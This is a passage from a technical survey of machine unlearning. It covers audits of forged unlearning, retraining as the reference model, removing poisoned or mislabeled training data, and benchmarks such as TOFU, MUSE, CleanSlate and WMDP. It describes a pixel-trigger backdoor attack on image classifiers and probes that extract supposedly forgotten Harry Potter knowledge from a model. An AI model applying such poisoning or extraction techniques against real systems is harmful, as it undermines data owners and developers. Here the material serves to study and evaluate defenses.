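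Such a forgery might not fool an auditor. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that the errors of existing forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences produced by honestly recomputing a training step. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable replacement examples are extremely rare. Under mild assumptions, the volume of examples whose update lies within ε of a given update shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of input dimensions and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For ε = 0.01 and d − r = 100, that factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could look for.

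These replies make lying harder, but they don't answer the main objection, because the weights still don't determine which data produced them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, and that a company should have to prove which procedure it ran. *zkUnlearner* (2025) develops such proofs using zero-knowledge cryptography, which lets a company prove that it ran a computation without revealing the data. It also adds defenses against two known ways of forging.

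The (ε, δ) definition already compares unlearning and retraining as procedures, by how likely each is to produce a given model. Two training procedures can reach the same weights with very different probabilities. But the comparison requires fixing the retraining procedure in advance, because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, someone free to choose how training samples its batches could make even the probabilities agree.

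### When the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions and then on safe behavior. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that, because of this staged training, local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, cannot reliably match a retrained model. Local methods are popular for language models because they don't revisit the enormous retain set.

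Their proof concerns gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than examples. Two models train on the same datasets A and B, one in the order A, B and the other in the order B, A, and end up with slightly different weights. Both then run gradient ascent on the same k forget-set examples, whose inputs form the matrix X. With step size η, the difference Δ between their weights after t steps is

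Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) XᵀX)^t Δ_0.

The labels cancel out of the difference between the two models. Each step multiplies the part of that difference that lies along the forget-set examples by a factor greater than 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the forget set is a single example with input 1, the two models predict 0.50 and 0.51 for it, and the step size is 0.05, then each step multiplies the gap by 1.1. After 50 steps, the gap grows from 0.01 to about 1.17. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they can't both be close to those of the same retrained model.

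The theorem by itself has little bearing on practice, since gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs long enough. Yu and colleagues therefore checked whether the divergence appears within a few steps. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals came first, second, third or last, while the other three stages stayed in the same order. They then unlearned the refusals with gradient ascent and two gentler local methods, NPO and SimNPO. The design is clean because removing the refusals leaves the same three stages in the same order, so all four versions of a model have the same retrained reference, apart from random variation.

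The four versions diverged within a few steps. After one epoch of gradient ascent on the smallest Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal had fallen by 7.9 if the refusals had come first in training and by only 0.2 if they had come last. Forgetting was slowest for the most recently learned material in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For the larger models, the effect of unlearning on grade-school math accuracy sometimes differed by 20 percentage points or more between orders. Yu and colleagues did not train the common reference model, so they can't say which version came closest to it, but versions that differ this much cannot all match it.

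The order also affected how deeply a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, a Llama model learned two wordings of each unsafe answer and a refusal, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, but in the other two the alternative wording also became less likely.

Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, no method that ignores the training history and uses only forget-set gradients can guarantee a match with retraining. They prove this only for gradient ascent in the linear case; the evidence for NPO, SimNPO and language models is experimental. The result does not cover methods that also use the retain set, such as datamodel matching and ReGUn, or methods that prepare for deletion during the original training. Using the retain set is the obvious alternative, but the amount of retained data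 needed tends to grow with the variety of what the model has learned.

### Choosing another safe reference

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* that a single retrained model is too narrow a target. A company could retrain with a different learning rate or network design and get a different model that is equally free of the deleted data. In their view, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model behaves like any of these, even if it differs from the one the original settings would have produced. They even accept a network with random weights because it contains nothing from the forget set, though KLoM with its usual reference would reject it.

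Georgiev and colleagues largely agree. They write the reference as safe(S_F), a distribution over models that does not depend on the forget set S_F. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" as long as the models are useful, which excludes the random network. Retraining with other settings or an average over several retrained models would also qualify, though their experiments use ordinary retraining. Because more than one reference qualifies, it is important to name one before measuring. A developer who chooses afterwards can pick whichever reference the unlearned model happens to resemble.

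Goel and colleagues propose a test that works for every such reference. Before training, they swap the labels of some images between two classes, as in the mislabeling experiments with SCRUB. After training, they use the unlearning method to delete those images. Retraining on the remaining, correctly labeled images would not teach a model the confusion caused by the swapped labels, whatever the training settings, so a model that still shows it has not unlearned. Because the developer has to plant the wrong labels before training, the test can reveal a bad method in the laboratory but can't show whether a company has deleted a particular customer's photographs.

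## Removing a behavior known only from examples

A company that finds tampered images in its training data usually knows only some of them, because datasets scraped from the web are too large to check in full. By contrast, a customer who wants her photographs deleted can say which ones they are. If the company deletes the tampered images it knows about and retrains, the new model still trains on the rest and may learn the same fault from them. An unlearning method that matched this retrained model perfectly would then have the same fault.

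### When the company finds only part of the bad data

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the bad data a developer has to find. They tampered with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In one CIFAR-10 test, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images by turning about three pixels white in the bottom-right corner and labeling the images as airplanes. A model trained on this data learns to call anything with the white pixels an airplane, which gives an attacker a backdoor. In the other CIFAR-10 test, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, 5,000 images in all.

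They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the tampered images as its forget set. The main score was accuracy on new images of the affected kind, which were images with the white pixels in one test and all images of cats and dogs in the other. They compared the results with those of a model retrained without any of the tampered images.

On the poisoned data, retraining without the known images brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80% of the poison. When the developer had found 70%, 150 poisoned images remained, 0.3% of the training set, and the backdoor still worked. SCRUB and ordinary fine-tuning also did poorly, because they train on a retain set that still contains the undiscovered images. With the cats and dogs, retraining improved steadily as the developer found more.

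One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known. It estimates how strongly each weight affects the loss on the forget set, divides this by the weight's effect on the retain set, and shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It does no further training, so the network can't relearn the backdoor from the undiscovered images. This works if the fault depends on a few weights. Some weights in the poisoned model had ratios around 800. In the model that confused two classes, no ratio reached 200, and SSD brought no improvement. SSD also lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points in the poisoning test.

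A model pushed away from a wrong label is repaired only if it then gives the right one. SCRUB did much better on poisoned tissue scans, even when little of the poison was known, because those scans have only two possible labels, cancer or no cancer. Pushing the model away from the wrong label therefore leaves only the right one.

### Why a few remaining images are enough

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference between the two tests to how much the bad examples have in common. An image with a random wrong label mostly teaches the model that one wrong label, so leaving the image undiscovered does little harm elsewhere. Poisoned images all share the white pixels, and a few of them are enough to teach the model a rule that applies to every image with those pixels.

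Training on the undiscovered bad images will teach the network the fault again, so REM is designed to control where in the network this happens. It adds new neurons to the trained model and makes the original part forget the known bad examples without using the retain set. It then trains on all the data to restore accuracy. During this training, each image passes through the original network and a random selection of the new neurons, except that all the known bad examples share one selection. That path learns the fault, and REM discards the new neurons at the end.

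The table shows results for a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 bad examples. They are averages over random wrong labels, swapped classes and poison, with 10% to 100% of the bad examples known. Potion is a successor to SSD.

| Method | Bad examples given their correct label | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
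| Retraining without the known examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

A method that matched the retrained model exactly would repair 53.6% of the bad examples, far fewer than REM. More computing power would not close this gap, because the retrained model is already the result of unlimited computation on the wrong data. The developer does not know which other images are bad. Goel and colleagues consider using the known bad images to find the others, but results from learning theory suggest that this can be impossible when few examples are known and the fault is subtle. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and their poisoning test provides at most 500 examples to learn from.

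If the developer understands the fault well enough to reproduce it, they can make new examples to replace the missing ones. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) applies the attacker's corruption to a separate set of images, trains the model further on them and subtracts the resulting change in the weights. This method doesn't require the original training data.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using one word for two problems. Let D be the training data, S the forget set, and A(D) the result of training on D, which varies with the random seed. They define:

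- Untraining S means producing a model indistinguishable from A(D \ S), a model trained on everything except the forget set.
- Unlearning a behavior means producing a model indistinguishable from A(D \ S_full), where S_full contains every example of the behavior in the training data and S is only a representative part of it.

Suppose the company knows 50 of the 500 poisoned images. The reference model for untraining then trains on 49,950 images, 450 of them poisoned, so a perfectly untrained model must still have the backdoor. The reference model for unlearning trains on only the 49,500 clean images and doesn't have the backdoor.

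Unlearning in this sense also means matching a reference model, though a different one from untraining's, rather than minimizing the rate of the behavior. A model that never saw a poisoned image will still call a real airplane an airplane when someone adds white pixels to it, and it will mistake a few birds for airplanes. A suppression target of zero "airplane" answers on images with white pixels would make the model worse.

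Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of simple shapes that the original model classifies correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After unlearning the behavior "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong and the other shapes right.

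The memorization score, which the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020, measures the difference between the deleted circles and the star. For an example x with label y it is

Pr[A(D) gives x the label y] − Pr[A(D without x) gives x the label y].

If models give a circle its label 99% of the time when they trained on it and 98% when they didn't, the circle's score is 0.01. If the rates for a star are 99% and 40%, its score is 0.59. A photograph of a cat labeled "chair" would score close to 1, since hardly any model would call the cat a chair without having seen that label. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another example, or how much training on x changes the model's answer for z.

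Untraining an example with low memorization and low cross-influence requires no change to the model, because a model trained without that example would behave the same way. If memorization is high but cross-influence is low, only the model's answer on that example should change. If both are high, untraining should also make the model perform worse on other examples. Unlearning a behavior, by contrast, can require a large change even when the model has memorized none of the examples in the forget set.

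Both scores measure one example at a time, so they can mislead when the forget set is large. If the training data contains a hundred copies of a photograph, each copy scores near zero because the other 99 remain, but deleting all hundred may change the model a great deal. Similarly, a model trained with differential privacy needs no change to untrain one record, but the guarantee weakens as more records are deleted.

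### How far the removal should reach

The forget set alone does not determine which behavior to remove. A forget set of two circles and a star could represent circles and stars, all shapes, or some property the three share. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that developers often can't list S_full, in which case they can't build the reference model either.

How far the removal extends beyond the examples depends on the model, the method and the retain set. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that an image classifier made to forget tigers in sketches also forgets them in photographs, clipart and paintings. Language models often generalize less. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster from a small Llama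 model. After unlearning with NPO on an earlier dataset, the model still revealed 16% of the facts when asked directly, and 92% when the question stated a fact and asked which event it belonged to. Training on a new dataset that included such reversed questions reduced the 92% figure to zero.

Training can also remove too much. With the earlier dataset, models trained with most of the methods could no longer answer a spelling question about the word "Challenger", which appeared only in the forget set. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the retain set defines the effective forget set, because it limits what training removes.

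Some capabilities have no S_full, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition. Their example is edge detection, which an image model may learn from many different kinds of training images. No natural subset of the data is responsible for it, so there is no meaningful model "trained without edge detection" to match. A developer who wants to remove such a capability can still choose a suppression target, which benchmarks such as WMDP use for hazardous knowledge.

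### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, and only where the forget set is precisely specified. A reader who sees "unlearning" in a 2026 paper therefore has to check which reference model, if any, the paper uses.

For the other goals, Yoon and colleagues propose names that describe the intervention. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, editing replaces one fact with another, and refusal training is a form of alignment. They propose these names because somebody has to decide what the interventions should cover. A developer who wants a model to forget bomb-making must choose between blocking step-by-step instructions and blocking much of chemistry. "Forget Stephen King" might mean forgetting his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. These questions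 can't be answered from the training data, so Yoon and colleagues treat them as matters of policy. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and reference, because many benchmarks now count a refusal as a deletion.

This objection also applies to the definition of Triantafillou and colleagues, because someone has to decide which examples belong in S_full. After that, their target is as objective as retraining without S. The decision is easy for poisoned images, since an image either contains the attacker's pixels and label or doesn't, but deciding which examples count as "bomb-making" is most of the difficulty in removing it.

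Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, use the word in yet another way. They hold that removing an example's influence includes removing the influence of similar examples. In their experiments, even retraining from scratch failed this standard when altered copies of the deleted image stayed in the data. But those copies would have affected the model even if the deleted image had never been in the data, so retraining did untrain the image. Their standard makes more sense as unlearning, with the image and all its copies as S_full. Someone whose photograph appears in ten cropped versions probably wants the influence of all ten removed.

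### Abilities that must go with the data

Matching the reference model faithfully can also remove useful skills. Yoon and colleagues call a skill a derived capability if a model gained it from the forget set and can apply it beyond that set. In their example of the unauthorized reasoning traces, suppose the model solves 65% of new mathematics problems after training on the traces and would have solved 45% without them. After deletion it should solve 45%. If it solves none, it has also lost skill that came from other data.

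Developers will often be reluctant to give up those 20 points. Yoon and colleagues accept that a method that keeps them may be useful, but would call it suppression or editing. They recommend testing the skill on new problems and comparing the result with the reference model's, since the score on the deleted problems is weak evidence of the skill. A backdoor is also a derived capability, but a harmful one, so removing it should improve the model. Goel and colleagues contrast this with privacy requests, where deleting correct data usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

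### Deleting half the trees

An experiment in *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) lets us apply both proposals to the same images. CIFAR-100 has 2,500 training images of trees in five classes. Tang and colleagues deleted a random half of them and retrained the model. It still labeled 71% of the deleted images correctly when training started from scratch, and 74% when it started from a pretrained model. A model retrained without any tree images gets all of them wrong, just as the model retrained without dog images got every dog wrong.

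If a photographer withdraws permission for those 1,250 images, both proposals set the target at 71% or 74% and differ only in whether they call the task untraining or machine unlearning. If the developer wants the model to lose the tree classes and has all 2,500 images, both set the target at 0%. The proposals diverge when the developer wants the classes gone but has only half the images. Triantafillou and colleagues would still aim to match a model trained without any tree images. Yoon and colleagues would class the task as suppression, because 1,250 examples of a broader target are not a precise forget set for that target.

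None of the methods in the experiment reproduced retraining without the 1,250 images. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retained images, at settings suited to removing whole classes, left 26% accuracy on the deleted trees in one version and 11% in the other. Both figures are far too low for the photographer's request and still too high for removing the classes. Unmerge, which subtracts an estimated forget-set component from the weights, lowered accuracy on both the deleted and the remaining trees, which is a fault in untraining but is what unlearning from examples requires. Methods that train on false labels preserved accuracy on the remaining trees but removed too little of what the model had learned about the deleted ones.

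When Tang and colleagues removed all the trees, a model could have low accuracy on them without matching the retrained model. Training on false labels made models confidently assign trees to wrong classes. For models trained from scratch, the outputs on trees after this false-label training had a divergence of 4.9 to 5.2 from the retrained model's outputs, compared with 2.9 for the best version of Unmerge.

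## Making a language model forget a book or an author

A language model that forgets a novel can write almost anything in place of what it forgot, whereas a classifier that forgets trees can only output one of its other labels. Researchers who want the language model to behave like one that was never trained on the novel therefore need to know what such a model would write.

### The Harry Potter experiment

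Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama-2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, forget the Harry Potter novels. They aimed to approximate the reference model that retraining without the books would produce. The original training took Meta more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while the forgetting method took about one.

Eldan and Russinovich first considered penalizing the model whenever it predicted the next word of the books correctly. But most words in a novel have little to do with its story. When a character says "My name is" and the next word is "Harry", the penalty mainly damages the model's knowledge of how people introduce themselves. They instead estimated, for each position in the text, which word a model that had not read the books would predict, and trained the original model to predict that word.

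Their first way of estimating it used a model that knew the books even better. They trained Llama-2 further on the novels until it completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt pointed to Harry Potter. If a word's logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability, rises during this further training, the word probably has to do with the books. They therefore computed

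v_generic = v_original − α · ReLU(v_further − v_original),

where each v lists the logits of all possible next words, v_further comes from the further-trained model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They set α to 5. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 8 in the original model and 9 in the further-trained one, while "his" has 7 and 6.5. The formula lowers "Ron" to 3 and leaves "his" at 7, so "his" becomes the new label.

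This fails when the original model is already nearly certain of "Ron", because further training hardly raises the logit. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions specific to the books, with ordinary replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They ran the original model on the text with these replacements and used its logits as v_original.

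After about 150 training steps, the model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the park to play basketball. A familiarity score based on 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests fell by at most a few points. The familiarity score's target is suppression, because lower always counts as better, although the training labels imitate a model that never read the books.

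Eldan and Russinovich reported a few leaks and invited others to look for more. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter from ten prompts, including an explanation of "muggle" that named Terry Pratchett as the author. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the changed model answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original. On easy questions, they could also read the right answer from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. The changed model had also lost familiarity with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, which nobody had meant to remove.

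These results refute the claim that the model could no longer recall Harry Potter. They are weaker evidence about whether it met the original aim of matching a model retrained without the novels, because that model would still have been trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites. It could probably explain "muggle" and answer some of the trivia, but how much it could answer is unknown because nobody has trained it.

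### Lowering the probability of a text

Many other methods lower the probability of the forget set directly. Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. Gradient ascent minimizes

L_GA = average of ln π_θ(y|x) over the forget set.

Like SCRUB's loss, this one has no lower limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a simple classifier, the training steps hardly shrink even after the forgotten answer has become very unlikely. In a language model, the same weights also produce all other text, so continued training soon ruins the model's general ability to write.

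In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a model and then asked it for a fictitious person's e-mail address. The model wrote "at" 128 times. The output's perplexity, a common measure of fluency, was an excellent 1.30, because each "at" was easy to predict from the previous ones.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to prevent this collapse. It minimizes

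L_NPO = (2/β) · average of ln(1 + r^β), with r = π_θ(y|x)/π_original(y|x).

The NPO loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, except that each example's contribution is multiplied by a weight w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start, r and w are both 1. Once an answer is a hundred times less likely than in the original model (r = 0.01), w is about 0.02 if β = 1, so that example hardly changes the model. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.77, and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

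Neither loss depends on the retrained model. NPO slows down as the forget set becomes less likely than it was under the original model, regardless of how likely it is under the retrained model.

Both losses also lower the probability of particular strings, which raises the probability of others. If training could change the logits directly, a gradient-ascent step of size η would lower the penalized word's logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and raise every other word's logit by η times that other word's probability. The most likely alternative therefore gains the most. Suppose a model completes a sentence with "Ron" 60% of the time, "Hermione" 30% and "Tom" 10%. Penalizing "Ron" for one step with η = 1 changes these to about 44%, 44% and 12%, with "Hermione" slightly ahead of "Ron".

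The same can happen with different wordings of an answer, so a fact can survive as a paraphrase. In Xu and colleagues' e-mail example, NPO produced an address that differed from the right one by one letter. This answer scored only 0.09 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the same order.

### A benchmark with invented authors

Nobody could compare the Harry Potter model with a retrained one, but *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that makes this comparison practical. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. No model could have learned about these authors in its original training, so to get the reference model, researchers only need to repeat a short fine-tuning run without the forget set, which contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

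Ignorance does not produce a ROUGE-L score of zero on these questions. Llama-2 scored 0.36 before it had seen any of the authors, presumably because the answers repeat words from the questions. TOFU instead asks how strongly a model prefers the truth. For each question q, it computes the truth ratio

R = (average of P(wrong answer|q)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased correct answer|q)^(1/length),

where the exponents prevent longer answers from scoring lower just for their length. The paraphrase is there to detect knowledge that survives in other words. If the five wrong answers have an average adjusted probability of 0.3 and the correct one has 0.6, R is 0.5.

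A model that never learned the material does not give true and false answers equal probability (a ratio of 1) on every question, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than others. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) compares two versions of a method. The version that made true and false answers about equally likely resembled the retrained model less than the other did.

TOFU therefore compares the ratios over the whole forget set with those of the retrained model, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test converts the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions into a p-value, which Maini and colleagues call forget quality. A low p-value means that the models are distinguishable, and researchers usually count anything above 0.05 as success. But a high p-value does not prove that the models are equal, particularly when there are few questions. The distributions can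 differ by about 0.30 at their widest point and still pass with the 40 questions about two authors, and by about 0.10 with the 400 questions about twenty authors.

None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tested produced a usable model that passed the test. Zhang and colleagues found that when the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at its sixth step and then moved away from it, much as SCRUB did with images. With twenty authors to forget, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed and kept the model useful. Giving the retain set more weight also improved forget quality, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on the retain set preserves the form of the answers, so the model fills familiar sentences with wrong facts, as the retrained model does.

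### A benchmark with both targets

The *MUSE* benchmark (2024) scores several properties separately, and Yoon and colleagues point out that these scores have different targets. Two scores use ROUGE-L to measure how well the model recites the deleted text and answers questions about it. Lower values count as better on both, whatever a retrained model would score. The privacy score compares how well a membership inference attack works on the unlearned model with how well it works on a retrained one.

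A method that forgets too much, as SCRUB did with the deleted dogs, can therefore do perfectly on the first two scores and badly on the third. For example, if the attack's AUC is 50% on the retrained model but 10% on the unlearned one, an attacker who reverses her ranking puts a deleted text above an unseen one 90% of the time.

### How the target changes the ranking

Xu and colleagues compared several methods on the TOFU test with twenty deleted authors. Their method, ReLearn, trains the model on new, deliberately vague answers, which may say, for instance, that fans can contact an author through the usual electronic channels. The versions of gradient ascent and NPO in the table also trained on the retain set. GPT-4o rated fluency from 1 to 5.

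| Method | ROUGE-L on deleted authors | Fluency on deleted authors | Answers about other authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 4.88 | 94% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.03 | 23% |
| NPO | 0.01 | 1.25 | 47% |
| ReLearn | 0.28 | 4.76 | 89% |

In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), a retrained Llama-2 had a ROUGE-L score of 0.40 on deleted authors. Of the three methods, ReLearn comes closest to that score, though its answers may still differ from the retrained model's. If lower ROUGE-L were always better, gradient ascent would rank first and ReLearn last.

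The same disagreement affects work on real books. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) fine-tunes a model on Harry Potter and then removes the books. It counts the removal as effective because the model reproduces the text less well than it did before the fine-tuning. If the target were to match the model as it was before the fine-tuning, this result would be an overshoot.

Forget quality can also mislead. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, a large apparent improvement though still a failing score, but the model still recited answers from the forget set word for word. TOFU's test uses a paraphrase of each answer, and gradient ascent had made the paraphrases less likely while leaving the original wording intact. When Cho and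 colleagues used the original answers in the test instead, forget quality was about 10⁻³¹. Another method scored almost perfectly when removing twenty authors, but the resulting model repeated the word "the" when asked about a deleted author.

Cho and colleagues therefore compare whole answers. They sample 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from the retrained one, and use them to estimate the KL divergence in both directions. Their score, FADE, is the sum of the two estimates. All five methods they tested left the model much farther from the retrained one than two models retrained with different random seeds are from each other. Gradient ascent, with or without training on the retain set, moved the model farther from the retrained one as training went on.

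One question was about the profession of an invented author's father. A retrained model answered "a professional videographer" about 30% of the time and otherwise guessed occupations such as dermatologist or dietitian. NPO lowered the probability of the videographer answer to about 10⁻¹¹ and also suppressed the retrained model's wrong guesses. Matching the retrained model would have kept those guesses, which are harmless for an invented author but would be made-up facts about a real one. A person who asks for deletion may well prefer ReLearn's vague answers.

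Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, leave out the retrained model because retraining takes a lot of compute. They prefer extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. If it needs the first 5 of 20 tokens, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Of the measures they tested, extraction strength gave the ranking of models that changed least when the researchers tried to recover the deleted knowledge, for example by further training.

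Even with this one measure, the ranking depended on how Wang and colleagues accounted for damage to other knowledge. Gradient ascent removed more but retained less than NPO. To compare the methods fairly, they mixed each unlearned model's weights with the original weights until both models did equally well on the retained data. NPO then did better on the deleted data, because gradient ascent's earlier lead had come from damaging other knowledge.

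### Copyright and a model without access

Copyright law offers another reason to compare a model with one that never saw a work. Infringement generally requires both access to the work and substantial similarity to it, so someone who independently writes a similar text has not infringed. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they choose a safe model that trained without access to C. In the strictest version of the definition, a model p is k-near access-free on a prompt x if

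p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x)

for every protected work C and every output y. If the safe model would write a certain chapter with a probability of one in a billion and k is 3, then p writes it with a probability of at most eight in a billion.

The bound limits only how much more often p produces a text than the safe model does, so p may produce the protected text less often. In the toy case of the employer's name, the fully suppressed model, which failed the two-sided privacy definition, needs a k of only log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, while the original model needs log₂(0.9/0.2), or 2.17. But the bound covers every output, so a model that writes "at" 128 times would need a very large k, because the safe model would almost never do that.

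Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data so that each protected work appears in only one part, train a model on each part, and combine the two models, q₁ and q₂:

p(y|x) = min{q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)} / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the minima over all outputs. At least one of the two models never saw any given work, and p can exceed that model's probability by at most a factor of 1/Z(x). Suppose q₁ trained on a novel and recites its next passage with probability 0.5, while its other two continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. For q₂ the three numbers are 0.001, 0.5 and 0.499. The minima are 0.001, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.501, so the combined model recites the passage with a probability of about 0.002. That is twice the probability under q₂, and k is about 1. The more the two models disagree, the smaller Z(x) becomes and the weaker the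 guarantee.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-freeness alone does not prevent infringement. A model can satisfy the definition and still enable a user to copy training works verbatim. One weakness is that the formula limits each response separately. If k is 1 and a user assembles a text from 30 responses, the combined factor can reach 2³⁰, or about a billion.

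Cohen's alternative, clean-room copyright protection, also takes the user's behavior into account. If a user's way of using the model would be unlikely to copy a work in a counterfactual setting without access to that work, the risk of copying should also be low with the real model. Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection when the training data strictly limits duplicate copies. The construction of Vyas and colleagues has a similar requirement, since it fails if both parts of the data contain the same work.

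### Who chooses the text to forget

Songs and books rarely meet that requirement. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) found text matching the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus. Lyrics also turn up in unexpected places, such as program code and a restaurant review. About a fifth of a recent song by The Weeknd even matched a corpus that predated it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

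A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can name the song but not these documents, so someone else has to choose the forget set. Jha and colleagues' benchmark, CleanSlate, tests this choice together with the unlearning method. It contains 4,616 songs and 50 books. Each request covers 50 works that the model can partly recite, and the aim is to stop the recitation while preserving facts about the works and the model's other abilities. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, has at least a 0.1% chance of producing exactly the next 100.

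The table compares forget sets found by keyword search of a training corpus with forget sets made from the works' own passages, including those in the test. SimNPO is a variant of NPO, UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions with the target words' scores lowered, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representations. The results are averages over three models.

| Forget set | Method | Fewer extractable passages, requested works | Fewer extractable passages, other works | Change on general tests (points) |
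|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |

With SimNPO, the outcome depends largely on the choice of forget set. Training on the search results barely suppresses the requested works. The exact passages suppress them completely but damage other abilities, and one Llama model lost 37.6 points on a set of hard reasoning problems. With UNDIAL, the choice matters much less. The forget sets also differed in size, and therefore in the number of training steps, which may explain part of the gap.

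No combination suppressed only the requested works. Jha and colleagues suspect that songs and books share too much of their supporting text. Other songwriters would be unlikely to object if the model also stopped reciting their lyrics, but most of the books in CleanSlate come from Project Gutenberg, a library of mainly public-domain texts that anyone may quote.

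## Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model

A developer who doesn't want a model to help someone build a biological weapon usually has no specific text to target, unlike a songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song. The relevant knowledge is spread over thousands of papers and web pages that nobody has asked to delete, and many of them are also useful for legitimate research. The developer mainly wants the model to be bad at the task, regardless of how well a model trained without those texts would do.

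### A public test for dangerous knowledge

Most work on this problem uses a test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000.

A public test of dangerous facts would spread them, so the questions serve as a proxy. They cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Li and colleagues kept 122 biology questions private because they were too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems reasonable. A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily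 dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

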